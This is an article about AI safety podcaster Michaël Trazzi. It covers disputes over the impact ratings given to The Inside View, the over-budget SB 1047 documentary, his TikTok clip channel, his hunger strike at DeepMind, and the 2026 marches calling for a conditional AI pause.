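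Trazzi objected most strongly to the rating of 0.2. He found it hard to believe his content was 60 times worse than Miles's, since his second most watched video was an interview with Miles. Labenz's channel was rated about 12 times higher than Trazzi's, yet Labenz had been happy to run the same Evans interview. Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7, with 6 for the audience, 0.45 for getting the message across and 1 for the message itself.

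To support the figure of 6, he reported that advertisers paid an average of $14.80 per thousand views with ads on his channel. Drew Spartz, who makes the AI Species videos, put the usual rate for long videos at $3 to $10. This is better evidence than testimonials because advertisers have no reason to favor him. But they pay for viewers with money in rich countries, who are not necessarily the viewers who might do alignment research. The average also covered the whole channel, which by then included the documentary.

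Abramovitch defended the ratings by saying that short clips have a much worse audience and that clips of other people's podcasts don't convey a message well. Both points are about TikTok, so they don't explain why two-hour interviews with alignment researchers should score 0.2. Trazzi had the better argument on this. Neel Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable, guessing that many viewers of such a niche channel were already interested in AI safety, though he thought 0.1 might be fair for TikTok. Nanda had been a guest on the show, but he later disputed Trazzi's first estimate for the TikTok clips, and Trazzi halved it.

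Abramovitch had a better reason for rating Miles highly. He asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Most of the 50 were people Abramovitch happened to meet over three days, so this was not a proper survey. Still, his results were closer to the evidence Chen had asked for in 2024 than anything available for *The Inside View*.

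Commenters also questioned whether minutes were the right measure. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, because speakers tend to put the most important points first. Dickens likewise thought the hundredth minute mattered far less to a viewer than the first. Abramovitch answered that nobody changes career because of a one-minute video, so longer viewing deserves credit nearly in proportion to its length. If Kaufman and Dickens are right, the study was too generous to long interviews, at least as introductions to AI risk. Their objection applies less to people already in the field, who might watch two hours of Evans to learn about his research.

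## Why did regular episodes stop, and what came next?

When Abramovitch and Chen scored *The Inside View* in September 2025, Trazzi had not added an episode to its audio feed for over a year. He doesn't seem to have announced an end to the show or explained why the interviews stopped, but his plans suggest that he drifted away from the podcast without quite deciding to end it. In August 2024 he still expected to spend the autumn on interviews. A documentary he had planned to make in six weeks then kept him busy until the following May, and that summer he found that short clips reached far more people.

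### What Trazzi said at the time

The obvious place to look for a reason is Trazzi's hour-long January 2024 episode, "Podcast Retrospective and Next Steps". He usually wrote detailed notes, but he published this episode with no description or outline, so there is little written record of the next steps. They probably didn't include ending the show, because within five weeks he had released full interviews with Holly Elmore and Evan Hubinger, and he was soon asking donors to fund a video or podcast every week for a year.

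The two risks in that proposal, slow production and competing commitments, are almost certainly forecasts, because Trazzi wrote them alongside his plans for the year. He phrased them as if they were already happening, so out of context they read like an account of why the project fell short. His later Manifund proposal for a TikTok channel has a similar passage on the "most likely causes" of reaching fewer people than he hoped.

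Some of these forecasts were more accurate than others. Trazzi kept up the weekly pace until August 2024, so slow production can't have been why he stopped then. Other commitments did get in the way, though the largest was also about AI safety.

In his August update to donors, Trazzi planned to record interviews in San Francisco in September and hoped the trip would also show him which research to cover next. Afterward, his "main focus" would be editing those interviews and doing new ones remotely, along with explainers and paper walkthroughs. Nothing in the update suggests that he was planning to end the podcast. He closed the project later, probably in 2025, without giving a reason.

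### The bill and the film

Under SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. A year later he signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, which doesn't require reasonable care but does require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

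Trazzi filmed his documentary in September and October 2024, around the time of the veto. He had proposed a one-hour feature, and while still raising money he reported 23 completed interviews, 17 of them long. He had released only four full interviews on the podcast all year. Trazzi was therefore still interviewing people that autumn, but he was no longer turning the interviews into podcast episodes.

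He also kept looking for people who disagreed. Samuel Hammond, an economist, had first attacked the bill as too aggressive but came to think it was worth passing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, supported it but thought it should have gone further. When another interviewee, Charles Foster, said he wouldn't call himself a proponent, Trazzi added a category for people in the middle.

The finished film had less room for this. Trazzi acknowledged that he left some valid criticisms of the bill out of the final cut because he had chosen to tell the story of how it passed and failed. One came from Leonard Tang, who argued for regulating the applications of AI instead and could have made that case at length in a two-hour episode.

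### Six weeks that became 27

Trazzi wrote in Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem* that he had planned to spend six weeks and $55,000 on the film, but it took 27 weeks and $157,000. He published a 30-minute version on 5 May 2025. Twenty-seven weeks before that was late October, so the figure probably leaves out most of the filming. Elsewhere he said he spent eight or nine months on the project.

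The delays built up one after another:

- **November:** The Curve, an AI conference, offered Trazzi an early screening. He hired an editor to get a rough cut ready, but they worked in a hurry, using software he later abandoned, and much of the result was unusable.
- **December:** He spent a lot of the month looking for a full-time editor, and then the holidays came.
- **January:** He couldn't yet afford to hire anyone to help the editor he had found, and the Los Angeles wildfires held that editor up too.
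- **February:** With more money, he had seven people working full-time, and they did most of the editing.
- **March:** The team added music, sound and motion graphics, most of which had to wait until the edit was final.
- **April:** The film was ready, but Trazzi waited for distributors. The New York Times's Op-Docs and Wired were interested, but the film didn't fit their publication policies.

Trazzi blames both the amount of funding and its timing. He ended up with more money than he had originally asked for, so he had to find and manage more people. But the money didn't all come at the start, and in the winter he had an ambitious film with almost nobody to edit it. He now thinks he should have set a fixed timeline with a realistic budget.

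He also thinks starting with the whole team in place would have saved two months, and working in person another month. If he is right about both, the film would still have taken about 14 weeks, more than twice the planned six. That plan was probably never realistic for a documentary that needed several editors, original music and a distributor.

Trazzi earned little from the film. He raised roughly $143,000, of which $119,000 came through the film's Manifund project and $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The rest came from Ryan Kidd. Editing was the biggest expense, while his salary was about 9% of the spending, or roughly $14,000. He spent about $14,000 more than he raised, so if he covered that gap himself, he earned almost nothing.

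### Was it worth the money?

The documentary had 20,000 views and 2,500 hours of watch time on YouTube, or seven and a half minutes per view. Its cost works out to about $63 per hour watched. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, reported $0.11 per hour for its video about "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid AI progress. By this measure, an hour of viewing cost about 570 times as much for Trazzi's film.

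The comparison leaves out another 100,000 views on X, for which Trazzi gave no watch time. If each lasted as long as the average YouTube view, the total would rise to 15,000 hours and the cost would fall to about $10 an hour, still about 95 times the figure for "AI 2027". That assumption is generous, because videos on X play as people scroll past.

The value of screenings and of reaching lawmakers is harder to measure. For a film about a bill, one legislator who watches it and changes a vote could matter more than thousands of YouTube viewers. But when Trazzi wrote the post-mortem, he was still in talks about showing the film at the UK Parliament, and he wanted to send it to lawmakers if he found the funding. Its influence on policy was therefore still mostly a hope. The film was also about a bill that had been dead for seven months, while the "AI 2027" video could appeal to anyone curious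 about the future of AI.

The documentary compares less favorably with Trazzi's own podcast. His interviews with Joscha Bach and Robert Miles each had more YouTube views than the film. If viewers watched as much of the Bach interview as they did of his other popular podcasts, it had about five times the film's watch time. The interview had been out longer and was one of his biggest successes, but it can't have cost anything close to $157,000.

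Trazzi suspected that people don't expect to watch a film on YouTube, and that a streaming platform would have suited his film better. Next time he would find a distributor before starting, spend more on marketing, and enter festivals first. He would also begin by explaining what AI safety is and why anyone would regulate AI, because many viewers had never heard of SB 1047. He could mostly skip this on the podcast, since many of his listeners already followed the field.

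### Clips of other people's interviews

In summer 2025, Trazzi tried to publish a TikTok every day. At first he edited his own footage, and when that ran out he turned to clips of other people's interviews. In *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, he confirms that most of his recent posts were such clips and says he switched because they reached many more people than what he had been making before. This seems to be the closest he has come to explaining why he left original interviews, although he was explaining a change in his short videos and didn't mention the podcast.

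In an older comment, he had asked whether donors would do better to fund new podcasts or to persuade the hosts of existing ones to cover more important topics. He guessed that Lex Fridman reached between one and ten million people per episode, far more than *The Inside View* had reached, and that $20,000 to $100,000 might be enough of an incentive.

That August, Trazzi asked for $40,000 on Manifund to keep posting clips for 20 weeks. He hoped for 6.5 to 10 million views and 15,000 followers by the end of the year. After four weeks he already had 5 million views across TikTok and YouTube, and 18,000 followers on TikTok. One clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, got 1.2 million of those views.

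The work left little time for interviewing. Trazzi said he spent five or six hours a day going through other people's podcasts to find the best moments, and two or three more editing and uploading.

Money may also have made a return less likely. Trazzi said he had paid himself for only two of the months he spent on the documentary, which taught him that he needed to pay himself to work productively for long periods. He set his rate for the clips at $2,000 a week. He had asked for less than half that for the podcast and received only part of what he asked for. He never said this was why he didn't go back, but returning to the podcast on those terms would have been hard to justify.

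Austin Chen, who gave the TikTok project a small amount of money, wondered how much someone can shape the narrative by selecting clips rather than making original content. Trazzi conceded that shaping it profoundly would require original content. He saw his job as amplifying people who were already doing original work but had no time to find and package the best parts.

Nathan Metzger, another commenter, noticed that some of the most popular clips didn't really touch on AI safety, and that none asked viewers to do anything. In one clip with 600,000 views, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that ChatGPT conversations might not stay private in a lawsuit. Trazzi replied that such clips bring in people who will later see more about safety, and that a call to action makes people leave, which limits how far a video spreads. About 0.5% of viewers clicked on his profile. His theory is plausible,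 since people often need to hear about a problem several times before they act. But he measured views and followers, which don't show whether anyone acted on AI risk.

### The hunger strike

Trazzi was about four weeks into the 20 when he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he was following Guido Reichstadter, an activist who had started his own strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco on 1 September 2025. Denys Sheremet joined Trazzi in London. Trazzi ended his strike on 11 September, while the other two planned to continue.

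The two strikes had different demands. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing dangerous AI immediately and to use its resources to end the race through international negotiations. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did the same. This is easier for a company to accept, because it wouldn't fall behind competitors by keeping its word. Agreeing also requires little of the company at first, since nobody has to stop until everyone agrees.

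In January 2026, the month Trazzi released a 22-minute film about the strike, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Stop The AI Race, the group Trazzi now organises protests with, reports that Hassabis was open to a conditional pause and notes that this had been the main demand in London. Being open to a pause is much weaker than committing to one, and it is unclear whether the strike influenced Hassabis, who could already have held that view.

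Trazzi has asked whether a chief executive could keep such a promise, or whether investors would replace Anthropic's Dario Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. As he understood it in November 2024, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors could not remove Amodei on their own. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. A public promise would help only if the person who made it stayed in charge or if it also bound the company.

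### Marches in San Francisco

Trazzi spent much of 2026 organising. On 21 March, Stop The AI Race marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask each chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of protesters outside Anthropic and quoted Trazzi, who thought a pause would be enforceable once everyone had agreed to it. The group's event page lists 189 people as having gone. The higher figure may count sign-ups or include people who joined along the way.

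Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at a second march on 11 July. The proposed condition for a pause now included China, which answers the objection that American companies would be stopping alone but makes the pause harder to achieve.

In September he called another march at short notice, this time on a Thursday morning. The plan was to walk from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, and ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people on Thursday 17 September, at what was probably the same protest. That was too few to test Elmore's idea that large protests could stigmatise building dangerous AI.
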